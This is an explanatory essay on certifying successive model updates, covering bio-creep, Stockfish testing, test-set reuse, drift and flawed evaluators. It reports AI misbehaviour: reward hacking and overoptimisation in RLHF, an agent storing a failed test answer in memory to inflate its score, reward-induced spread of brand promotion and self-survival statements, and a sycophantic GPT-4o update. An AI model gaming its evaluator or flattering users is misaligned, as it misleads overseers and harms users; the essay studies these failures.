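Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in programs that help doctors with diagnosis. One of its examples is ContaCT, which checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist.

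At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. It had proposed letting manufacturers install updates under a protocol agreed in advance, but hadn't specified what tests the protocol should contain. Feng and colleagues assumed that manufacturers might propose anything, including harmful changes. A manufacturer may want a simpler model, or may overfit its training data without noticing. Companies have also changed products for purely financial reasons, since competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

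The study scores each model on sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the model detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears). An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than ε and at least one improves.

Under this rule, a series of acceptable updates can make both measures worse. With ε at 5 points, suppose the first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 points of specificity. Each update is acceptable compared with the model before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. The final model would not have been acceptable as a direct replacement for the original, because it improves on neither measure.

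Feng and colleagues compared two simple protocols with two that control an error rate. The simple ones are Baseline, which tests each proposal against the first approved model, and Reset, which tests it against the current one. Both run every test at a 5% level, with no limit on errors over the whole series.

The third protocol controls the expected bad approval count (BAC). An approval is bad if the new model would be an unacceptable replacement for any previously approved model. The BAC protocol therefore tests each proposal against all of those models, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. The additional comparisons don't use up more of the error budget, because a bad proposal is approved only if it passes every comparison, including at least one it should fail, and the probability of wrongly passing that one is at most the test's level.

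In the simulations, this protocol kept the expected number of bad approvals within any window of 15 time points to at most 0.2. A test's share of the budget becomes available again once the test leaves the window. With an endless window, no share would become available again, and approvals could dwindle as they do under a fixed budget for the whole chain.

The fourth protocol controls bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR). It uses the same comparisons for approval and keeps a list of benchmarks, which are approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. It limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and a similar ratio for benchmarks that aren't real improvements. Each new benchmark allows looser tests afterwards. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could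 inflate that number by alternating between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

### What the simulations found

In the first simulation, the manufacturer tried to cause bio-creep by proposing updates like the pair above for 200 time points. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternately declined for ten and improved for ten until time point 100. Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with ε set to 5 points. The table gives the average final sensitivity and the average number of updates approved. Specificity was always within half a point of sensitivity.

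| Protocol | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Updates approved | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Baseline (first model) | 77.9% | 1.2 | 74.9% | 42.4 |
| Reset (current model) | 71.5% | 8.9 | 80.1% | 2.7 |
| BAC (all approved models) | 77.8% | 1.0 | 79.9% | 1.9 |
| BABR (all approved models) | 77.7% | 0.9 | 79.9% | 1.9 |

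Reset lost about 7 points in the first simulation and did best in the second. Baseline limited the loss in the first simulation, where no available model was better than the first one. In the second, once better models existed, it approved almost any change because nearly everything beat the first model. BAC and BABR, which compare with all approved models, had no bad approvals in either simulation, though 50 runs each doesn't rule out an occasional one.

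The main drawback of these stricter protocols was delay. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same model on more and more patients. Every protocol that allowed updates ended at about 95% or 96% sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when every update was approved automatically, 84.0% with Reset, and 82.5% with BAC or BABR. A slow protocol could catch up because small improvements eventually added up to one large enough to detect.

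In the fourth simulation, each proposal was only 4 points better than the current model, which made catching up harder. Average sensitivity was 77.1% with Reset, 75.7% with BABR and 75.3% with BAC. The paper's text gives a 4-point difference between the final models under Reset and BABR, but its results table lists both at 80.2%.

These results depend on the patient population staying much the same. In a final simulation, the proposed models were worse on average than the current one but looked better at certain times. The BAC protocol approved some of them and ended at 63.3%, whereas keeping the first model would have given 77.3%. Comparing each proposal with a larger number of earlier models offers no protection if the comparisons go out of date.

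Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic protocol they studied can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### What each reference policy permits

The choice of reference matters for any chain that allows small losses. Suppose π0 scores 50, the chain has reached 80, and the tolerance is 5 points. If every certificate is correct, the rules have these effects:

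| Candidate must pass against | Prevents | Still permits |
|---|---|---|
| π0 only | Any policy below 45 | A fall from 80 to 45 in one adoption |
| Incumbent only | A fall of more than 5 points in one adoption | Repeated falls of 5 points, with no floor at π0's level |
| π0 and incumbent | Any policy below 45, and a fall of more than 5 points in one adoption | A fall from 80 to 45 over seven adoptions |
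| Every policy adopted so far | Any policy below 75 | A total fall of 5 points from the best score |

Testing against the incumbent alone is enough if the tolerance is zero, because a series of real improvements can't end below its start. With a positive tolerance, also testing against π0 limits how far performance can fall below π0, but most of the gains made since then can still be lost. To protect those gains, a team also has to test against the best earlier policies.

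A team can also fix the total tolerance in advance and divide it among the rounds, but smaller tolerances require many more questions. If ten rounds share a total of 5 points, each has a tolerance of 0.5 points, and reliably approving a tie could take 840,000 questions by the 21/μ² formula. That is 100 times as many as with a tolerance of 5 points per round.

Under any of these rules, testing the final policy directly against π0 still measures the total gain, and the uncertainty doesn't grow with the number of rounds. After 30 rounds with a 10-point tolerance, the separate certificates might together allow the score to fall to zero. But if the final policy scores 25 points better than π0 on 2,000 new questions, the Hoeffding test certifies a gain of at least 19.5 points, whatever happened in the rounds between.

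The team has to keep π0 runnable and test it on the same questions as the final policy. Comparing today's score with π0's score from years ago would mix the effect of the new policy with any change in the tasks. A comparison with π0 also can't reveal a recent decline. If scores rose from 50 to 80 and then fell to 70, the test against π0 would correctly show a gain of 20 points, but only a comparison with the policy that scored 80 would show the loss.

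### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program, has grown stronger through a long series of tested changes. Contributors propose changes, called patches, and the Fishtest system plays each patched version against the current one on volunteers' computers. A patch meant to strengthen the program must pass two tests, the first with 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the second with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells contributors to submit each idea separately and warns that maintainers may still reject a patch that passes, for example if it adds much complexity for little benefit.

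The tests are sequential, which means that they stop as soon as the results are clear enough. Each one compares two possible effects of the patch on playing strength. It stops when the games are about 19 times as likely under one as under the other, which gives an error rate of roughly 5% on each side. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the values that Stockfish uses:

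| Purpose of the patch | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Make the program stronger | 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 2.5 |
| Simplify it without making it weaker | −1.75 and 0.25 | −1.75 and 0.25 |

The unit is normalized Elo, a version of the usual rating scale for chess players. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that with this version, the expected length of a test depends only on the chosen values, regardless of how often games end in draws.

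The same document treats the running result as a random walk, which makes it possible to estimate how often a patch passes both of its tests. If the patch has the same effect in fast and slow games, the chances are about:

| True effect of the patch | Passes as an improvement | Passes as a simplification |
|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | almost never | 0.25% |
| −0.75 | almost never | 25% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
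| 1 | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 77% | almost always |

Stockfish's standard for improvements is strict enough that a useless patch gets through about once in 1,700 attempts. Its standard for simplifications lets through most patches that don't change playing strength, and some that slightly reduce it. Contributors need permission in advance to use the simplification standard for anything else, because the maintainers don't want people to prefer it to the stricter tests.

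The looser standard can pass a patch that loses slightly more games than it wins. In August 2026, a Stockfish patch won 65,927 slow games and lost 65,943, according to *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) on Next Chess Move, a site that reproduces Stockfish's change log. The patch passed because a result that close to even over 253,488 games is much better evidence for a gain of 0.25 than for a loss of 1.75.

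Stockfish's developers also run regression matches to check the combined effect of many patches. Each patch is tested against the latest development version, but the matches that track overall progress use the last full release as the opponent, according to a reply in *Quick question*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess. The opponent in the overall check therefore stays fixed while the development version changes.

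This check caught a decline in January 2020. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) records that a regression match showed a loss of strength after maintainers had merged five recent patches. They tested removing each patch separately, then all five together. The version without the five won 1,079 slow games and lost 964 against the version with them. The maintainers removed all five, and the regression match then came out even. They also announced that they would tighten the test limits.

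Individual improvements are often tiny. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642* (2026) describes a new neural network that passed its slow test with 38,739 wins and 38,186 losses in 149,646 games. That is a gain of about 1.3 points on the ordinary Elo scale. Detecting such gains takes a lot of computing, and the Stockfish team reported with version 16 that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of processor cores.

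The gains between major releases are much larger. Stockfish 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than version 14 in the project's own tests. Version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, and versions 17 and 18 each gained up to 46 over the version before. A player with a 46-point advantage can expect to score about 57% of the points in a match, counting a draw as half a point.

These four gains add up to as much as 178 Elo points, which would give version 18 an expected score of about 74% against version 14. The sum is a rough estimate, partly because three of the figures are "up to" values. Chess results also depend on the opponent, so a program could get better at exploiting its predecessor's weaknesses without becoming much stronger against other opponents. Stockfish's success in tournaments against other programs is good evidence that its progress is more general, but measuring the total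 gain since version 14 would require a direct match between the two versions.

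## Why old test data cannot simply be used again

Stockfish plays as many new games as it needs for each test. Chains that learn from patients, customers or human judges lack an unlimited supply of new data, which gives their owners a strong reason to reuse the same test set in every round.

### How a test result shapes the next candidate

The trouble builds up in steps:

1. A candidate's score on a test set is partly quality and partly luck with those particular questions.
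2. The team keeps what seemed to work and drops what didn't, so lucky changes are more likely to survive.
3. The next candidate builds on the surviving changes, and so leans towards whatever suits those questions.
4. If the team tests it on the same questions, the luck counts again, and the score is too high on average.

Very little information is enough to cause this. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team writes 100 programs that answer at random. The team learns only whether each program scored above or below 50%. It reverses every answer of the programs that scored below, and then combines all 100 by majority vote. On new questions the combination is still right half the time, but on the old ones it does much better:

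| Random programs combined | Score on the reused questions | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |

On 1,000 fresh questions, a Hoeffding test with δ at 5% certifies that a program beats guessing if it scores at least 53.9%. The combination of 100 programs would pass on the reused questions nearly every time. This team exploits the test deliberately, but a search that keeps whatever raises the score can do so unintentionally.

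### Daedalus2

Daedalus2, the variant that Thomas and colleagues ran in their repeated experiments, keeps its old test data after an adoption and uses them to help judge later candidates. Those data also indirectly affect which candidates the search chooses. The first test set determines whether the system adopts the first candidate, and therefore which policy collects the next training data. The search then uses those training data to choose the second candidate. This loop does not exist before the first adoption, because π0 collects all the data regardless of the test results.

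Keeping the data makes the tests much more sensitive. On Mountain Car, each round added 40 test episodes. After an adoption, Daedalus starts again with 40, while Daedalus2 has 720 after 18 rounds. If the error allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about a quarter as large with 720 episodes as with 40.

Thomas and colleagues defend the variant by arguing that reusing old test data does little to steer the search towards policies that will pass a test on the same data. They also expect any bias to be far outweighed by how extremely conservative their concentration inequality is. Their results in three tasks fit this view, with an error rate of zero in two and below 0.6% in the third, against an allowed 5%.

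These rates don't show that reuse is safe in general. Each candidate only had to beat π0. If π0 scores 50 and a candidate's true score is 70, a bias of 5 points doesn't change the decision. But in a chain whose incumbent scores 69, the same bias could lead to adopting a candidate with a true score of 66. The search also used little information from the test data. A search with access to the failed test cases can fit them far more closely.

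Caution doesn't justify reusing data with the bootstrap, either. Thomas and colleagues checked their bounds on fresh samples from a skewed distribution, where the concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials at any sample size. The bootstrap's error rate was already near the full 5% allowed, so a bias from reused data could push it over the limit. Its low error rate in the chains probably came from the low bar that new policies had to clear. The digital marketing experiment also repeated each variant only ten times, and ten runs without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% per run.

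### How many questions one test set can answer

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) formulated the general problem, in which an analyst uses one dataset to answer a series of questions and may choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

If a test reports only pass or fail, there are two possible candidates for the second round, one for each result. There are four for the third round, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ in total over 100 rounds. A bar strict enough to hold for all of them at once also holds for the ones that actually appear. The size of the test depends only on the logarithm of this number, which is about 69. If the chain stops after five adoptions, fewer sequences of results are possible, and the count falls to about 79 million.

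For the paired Hoeffding test, with a bar of 5.5 points and a total failure probability of 5% over 100 tests, this gives:

| Arrangement | Questions needed in total |
|---|---|
| New questions for every test | 507,000 |
| One set for all tests, any number of adoptions | 48,000 |
| One set for all tests, stopping after five adoptions | 14,000 |

A single test with the same bar needs 2,000 questions. Reusing a test set can therefore save many questions, provided the set is large enough and the search receives only the pass or fail results. A team that keeps reusing 2,000 questions with the 5.5-point bar has no such guarantee.

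If any number of adoptions is allowed, the required test set size still grows in proportion to the number of tests. The Ladder, a method that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, slows this growth by revealing less about the scores. Its leaderboard shows a new best score only if an entry beats the old best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With steps of 5 points on a 100-point scale, the leaderboard can show at most 20 new best scores, however many entries are submitted.

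A larger step reveals less but makes the announced score coarser. At the best compromise, for k entries and n questions, the error in the best score shrinks in proportion to

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

If we ignore constants, 100,000 questions give an error of 5.4 points after 100 entries and 5.9 points after 10,000. The error barely grows with the number of entries, but halving it takes about eight times as many questions.

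The reusable holdout instead limits what each answer reveals. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) let the analyst use a training set freely but reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout compares the training average with the held-out average. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ too much, the analyst has overfitted, and Thresholdout returns the held-out average plus random noise. The noise hides small accidental differences like those the majority vote exploited, which averaged 1.3 points per program.

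The required size of the held-out set grows with the logarithm of the total number of questions, but with the square root of the number that reveal overfitting. Equivalently, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of overfitted candidates the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the set's size, so doubling the set allows about four times as many. The 2014 paper shows that more elaborate methods can answer a number of adaptive questions exponential in the size of the dataset, but these methods require too much computation for most real problems.

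### A correction for overlapping samples

Agents that rewrite their own prompts often learn much more from a test than whether they passed. In the TRUST experiments, the agent received feedback each round on up to 40 examples drawn from a pool of 200, and these were then returned to the pool. By the fifth round, the agent had already seen about 59% of the examples drawn, and by the eleventh, about 89%.

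TRUST allows for this by making the test stricter as the overlap grows. A parameter β sets the size of the correction. With β = 0.01, the tolerance drops from 10 points to 8 when every example in the draw is old, so the test must show that the candidate is less than 8 points worse than the incumbent. If half the examples are old, the correction is 1 point.

The guarantee rests on an assumption that reuse inflates an unacceptable candidate's average result by no more than this allowance. Gao and colleagues give no way to find the right value of β from data, so the owner has to guess it. They tried four values with one language model on HotpotQA, using five random seeds for each:

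| β | Largest correction (points) | Adoptions without improvement | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23.33% | 10.97 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 10.00% | 11.58 |
| 0.03 | 6 | 0% | 7.13 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0% | 2.80 |

The trend is in the expected direction, but the evidence is weak. The 23.33% figure has a standard error of 14.53 points, and both numbers are consistent with only two of the five runs having adopted anything useless. The experiment also can't separate the effect of correcting for reuse from that of a stricter test. With β = 0.05 and fully reused examples, the correction cancels the whole 10-point tolerance, and a smaller tolerance would reduce bad adoptions even on fresh data.

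A second experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how large the bias can become. The agent used the same 20 examples to propose changes and to test them, and it adopted any change that raised the score. The average gain on those examples reached 24.44 points. On 100 separate examples, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round and became a loss of 2.15 points by the tenth. The gap of nearly 27 points averages almost 3 points per round, more than β = 0.01 would cover. However, this test was deliberately harsh, and the assumption behind β applies only to candidates that lose at least 10 points.

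In one change adopted in that experiment, the agent stored a question it had failed, about a Lady Gaga remix album, in its memory with the correct answer. When the same question came up in the test, the agent retrieved the answer and its score on that question rose from 0 to 1. But the memory hurt the agent on new questions. A question about a South Korean group's debut album also contained the word "album", which triggered the memory and caused the agent to leave out a paragraph it needed. On the 100 separate examples, 13 scores fell, none rose, and the average dropped from 54.55% to 48.00%.

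### New draws from a fixed pool

Wu and colleagues prove that a team can draw a new random sample from the same pool for each test, but only to support a narrower claim about the average difference over that pool. Once the team has frozen the candidate and the incumbent, each item in the pool has a fixed difference between their scores. New random draws, with replacement, therefore give an unbiased estimate of the average. This holds even if the search has already seen every item, because the new draws are independent of the search.

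The certificate therefore covers performance on that pool. An agent that memorises the pool's answers does perform better on it, and the test will correctly detect the improvement.

The proof fails if the team picks the candidate after seeing the current draw, changes the model or the scoring during the test, or drops items because of how the policies performed on them. An old sample counted a second time is not a new draw.

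How well the pool's result applies to other cases depends first on the pool's size. For a candidate chosen without any knowledge of the pool, Hoeffding's inequality with δ at 5% bounds the difference between the pool's average gain and the true gain at 1.1 points for 50,000 items, but at 17.3 points for 200. Drawing a million times from the same 200 examples would measure the gain on those examples very precisely, but the 17.3-point bound would stay the same. Once results from the pool influence the candidates, these bounds are too small.

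The ImageNet-100 run by Wu and colleagues drew two tests from a pool of 49,968 images. Each test covered about 19,600 distinct images, and about 7,700 would be expected to appear in both by chance. The adopted model gained about 12 points both in the test and on images outside the pool, so there was no sign of overfitting. But this was the first candidate tested on the pool, and it had been selected using a separate set of images. The result doesn't show whether a pool would remain reliable after dozens of adoptions.

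### When the world changes

Even completely new data can describe conditions that no longer hold when the policy is used. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) studies certified improvement under such drift. The goal is for the new policy to be at least as good as the old one in a future episode, with high probability. No amount of past data can support that claim if the world can change arbitrarily.

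Even if the world can only change slowly, a policy's performance can still change quickly. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so returns lie between −20 and 20. If the probabilities of the next state shift by a total of 0.001 per episode, then under the bound that Chandak and colleagues derive, a policy's performance can change by up to 0.38 per episode. At that rate, it could cross the entire range in about 105 episodes. They give an example that reaches the bound exactly, so a better proof wouldn't tighten it.

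The SPIN method assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend over time, plus independent noise. It uses importance sampling to estimate what a candidate policy would have scored in each past episode, then fits a trend to those estimates to forecast the candidate's future performance. The candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its forecast exceeds the upper bound on the current policy's forecast.

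This can reverse the result of an ordinary test. Suppose that over 30 days the incumbent's score rises from 55 to 61, while the candidate's estimated score falls from 70 to 62. The candidate's score is higher every day, by 8 points on average. But if both trends continue for another 30 days, the incumbent will score 67 and the candidate 54.

The assumption suits gradual changes such as a robot's motors wearing out or a customer's interests shifting. It excludes sudden jumps, such as damage to the robot or a new sensor. Practitioners can check how well the trend fits past data, but that can't rule out a jump next month. SPIN also requires that the system's own past actions don't cause the drift.

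### When the policy changes its own cases

A chain can easily violate that last requirement, because each adoption may change who uses the system and what they ask of it. Suppose 80% of a help desk's questions are easy and 20% are hard. The incumbent scores 90 on easy questions and 40 on hard ones, an average of 80. The candidate scores 95 and 35, an average of 83, so it will correctly pass a large enough test on fresh questions. Customers then start answering the easy questions themselves by copying the candidate's earlier replies, and 60% of the remaining questions are hard. On this new mix the candidate averages 59, and the incumbent would have averaged 60.

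In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) treats this as a general problem for self-improving agents. Most published guarantees assume that the tasks and the evaluator stay independent of the learner. When an agent's behaviour shapes the tasks or the evaluator, the guarantees no longer apply, although their conclusions may still be true.

Sengupta models such feedback with the theory of performative prediction, from work by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. The theory assumes that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the cases. If this sensitivity is below a threshold, and the loss function that training minimises is smooth and strongly curved, repeated retraining converges on a final policy. When the sensitivity is half the threshold, each round at least halves the distance to that policy, so after ten rounds less than a thousandth of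 the original distance remains. The final policy is the best response to the cases it brings about itself. The result doesn't establish that every round is an improvement, and some other policy might attract easier cases and score higher.

Sengupta's system applies the idea by keeping changes small and widening the error allowance according to how sensitive the cases are to the policy. It remains an open conjecture in the paper whether the published guarantees hold under the feedback with these measures in place.

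Some assumptions do restore a guarantee. If the candidate is at least as good as the incumbent on every type of case, no change in the mix can reverse the result, so a team can test each type separately. In the help desk example, testing hard questions separately would have revealed the candidate's weakness. A team can also assign new users at random to the two policies during the same period. Both policies then face the same outside conditions, and the comparison includes each user's reactions. But it doesn't measure effects that appear only when everyone has the new policy, for example when customers share its answers with one another.

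### What new data cost

A fresh test can be quick when labelled data already exist. In the ImageNet-100 run, computing the answers for 25,000 paired draws took about 31 seconds, compared with 70 minutes to train the three candidates for that round. The labels came with the dataset. If a person had needed three minutes to judge each pair, the test would have taken 1,250 hours of work.

At three minutes per sample, the earlier ten-round example would take some 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. An automatic judge would cost much less, but its errors would affect every certificate. A team can still add used test data to the training set once it has new data for the next test.

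Long tasks make testing slow even when scoring is automatic. If an agent needs a day per task, the 81,000 comparisons in the tenth round take 162,000 days of running time, because each comparison runs both policies. That is 162 days on 1,000 machines. Sengupta left the certified test for changes to the agent's harness out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run. In single runs on the 52 software tasks in those experiments, the system solved four more tasks than its control with one strong model and five more with another. A Hoeffding test at the 5% level would have required a gain of 18 tasks.

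Adding judges or machines doesn't speed up testing when the outcome is slow to appear. If a crop-management policy needs a full growing season for each test, ten rounds take ten years, and the soil and climate may change before the last test is complete.

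## What happens when the evaluator is wrong

A chain can test every candidate on fresh data, stay within its error budget and still produce worse policies, because a certificate covers only the evaluator's score. If the evaluator scores worse policies higher, a valid test will certify them.

### Random and systematic error

Random errors vary from one answer to the next and favour neither policy. Suppose a judge marks each answer right or wrong, and makes a mistake at random 10% of the time. A true gain of 5 points then looks like 4 points on average, but the team can still detect it with about 1.6 times as many questions. A candidate with no true gain still shows none on average.

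Systematic errors shift scores in the same direction every time. For example, a judge may give extra credit for long answers. This credit cancels out when the test subtracts one policy's score from the other's, as long as both write equally long answers. But if the candidate writes longer answers than the incumbent, the extra credit counts as a gain, and using more questions won't remove it.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator overrates the candidate's gain by 0.02 in every round. If each candidate is 0.005 worse than the incumbent, its measured gain is 0.015. After 20 adoptions, the measured gains add up to 0.30, but the true score has fallen by 0.10. The next table applies the Hoeffding test at 5% to this chain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the differences between scores.

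| Questions per test | Chance that each candidate passes | Certified gain after 20 rounds | True change after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | almost none | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 5% | about 0 | −0.005 on average |
| 60,000 | almost certain | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | almost certain | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Unlimited | certain | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The small tests avoid the damage only because almost no change passes them, even one with a real gain of this size. Larger tests make false certificates more likely and increase the certified gain.

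Comparing the final policy directly with π0 doesn't help with the same evaluator, which will again show a gain of 0.30. But a slower, more trustworthy evaluator could make that one comparison. By the 21/μ² formula, about 2,100 careful judgements are enough to detect the total loss of 0.10, while detecting the loss of 0.005 in a single round could take 840,000.

If the evaluator's error on any policy is at most b, the true gain over the whole chain is at least the measured gain minus 2b, however many rounds there are. An imperfect evaluator can therefore support a large total gain if b stays small. But the chain selects policies with high scores, and some policies score highly because the evaluator overrates them.

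### How a search finds the errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a learned reward model usually scores the policy's answers in place of people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation, which commonly happens when the reward model stays fixed. The policy's score under the reward model keeps rising, while its true quality rises at first but then often starts to fall.

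*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the problem as decision-making with a misspecified model and compares it with the feedback loops of adaptive data analysis. Fresh questions remove the bias from reused test data but not the bias from a wrong reward model, because the same model scores the new answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed overoptimisation in clinical counselling and creative writing. When they trained a policy on the reward model alone, the policy's score from that model kept rising, but its results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that the reward model favoured spread to most answers, and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score.

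In Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues' remedy, a language model periodically reads the answers produced in training and writes penalties for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. This allowed longer training and gave better results on the external benchmarks. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had discovered, which suggests that retraining alone hadn't removed its errors.

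### Retraining the reward model in every round

Many developers rely on retraining. They collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model to them, train the policy against it and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how well this works over four rounds.

Wolf and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained much smaller reward models, with 70 million or 160 million parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then trained a language model with 410 million parameters against a small reward model for 6,000 steps per round. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Because the gold model could score every answer, they could check whether quality improved as training raised the small model's score.

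They varied what carried over from one round to the next:

| Carried over | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The newest only, a combination of all their scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference with the smallest models, but combining scores helped more with larger ones |
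| Policy | Continue from the last policy, blend it with its own starting point, or restart from the original | Restarting was the most robust |

Overoptimisation shrank over four rounds, mostly in the first three, but a small amount remained under every design. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative when the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. After four rounds, the policies that restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold score even at that distance. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of rewards and found that the mismatch between the small and gold models grew again at large distances in every round, which the average scores partly hid.

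The choice of starting policy matters most for a certified chain, which normally builds each candidate on the incumbent. Building on the incumbent did worst. The continued policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Blending helped on average, but the most badly damaged runs did not recover.

These runs had no acceptance test, however, so every damaged policy became the start of the next round. A test with the gold model as evaluator could have rejected those policies, while a test with the small reward model would probably have approved them. The results also suggest that a team could build the chain differently, by training each candidate from π0 on all the comparisons collected so far and then testing it against the incumbent. Progress would then accumulate in the comparisons, though Wolf and colleagues note that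 restarting limits how far the policy can move.

Human labels can be systematically wrong, an important difficulty that the simulation also leaves out. The gold model's preferences defined what was good, so its labels could not have this problem.

### When the policy shapes its own judge

Retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors, because the reward model trains on answers the policy produces. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's current answers will change it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the policy can then settle on poor answers with high rewards, and that retraining on those answers can strengthen the errors that led to the high rewards. In the paper's small neural-network experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple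 to represent true quality. Larger reward models did substantially better.

The correction lowers the reward for answers that the reward model overrates, especially when retraining on such an answer would change the reward model a lot. In practice nobody knows an answer's true quality, so a second version compares the answer's scores before and after the latest retraining. If the score has just fallen, the old score was probably too high.

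Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on a language model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds, with a frozen copy of the model standing in for the human judges. A separate AI judge then compared the results on 817 questions. The version that knew the simulated judges' preferences beat standard training by 440 wins to 256, and the version without this knowledge won narrowly, 242 to 201, with ties on the other questions. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and they trained only the last part of the reward model.

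Fresh comparisons can also spread an unwanted behaviour even when every judgement is reasonable. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model to give good answers that often contained the word "AI" and poor answers that didn't. When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79% of the time. But it also preferred good answers, so in 41% of the resulting pairs only the winning answer contained the word, while in 0.12% only the losing answer did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. The reward model learned to favour the word, and training raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%.

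Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds, adding new comparisons each time and restarting the policy from the initial model. The word spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the new pairs had the word in both answers, which weakened the link between the word and winning. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

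A certified chain could adopt this behaviour even if every certificate were correct, because people really would prefer each candidate's answers overall. Once both the incumbent and the candidate use the word in every answer, comparing their answers gives no information about the behaviour. The team would have to suspect it and test for it separately. The same effect appeared with brand promotion, political propaganda and statements favouring the model's own survival.

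Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into their starting model and leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. There is some evidence for a milder version. When they trained two ordinary models with reward models fitted to the biased comparisons, the share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

### Tests with real users

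A team can limit the damage by using the reward model only to propose candidates and testing them on a real outcome. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with its social chat characters. The company built 15 successive versions of the model, using newly collected conversations and judgements. It compared versions by randomly assigning users to the new or the old one for seven days. The tests measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, which is how much active users used them.

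Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved engagement, all except version 12. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from ordinary users, compared with 50% to 65% for the successful versions. But engagement breadth rose by only 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was just 43.7%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign of overfitting. The threshold is based on very few versions, but the user test did reveal an error that didn't show in the reward model's score.

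Engagement is only a stand-in for what users gain, since people may chat more without being better off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a harmful update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Automatic evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the launch.

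One change in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial also relied partly on such ratings, so it could favour them too. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely and given the company more confidence in the wrong decision. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

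### When people cannot judge the answer

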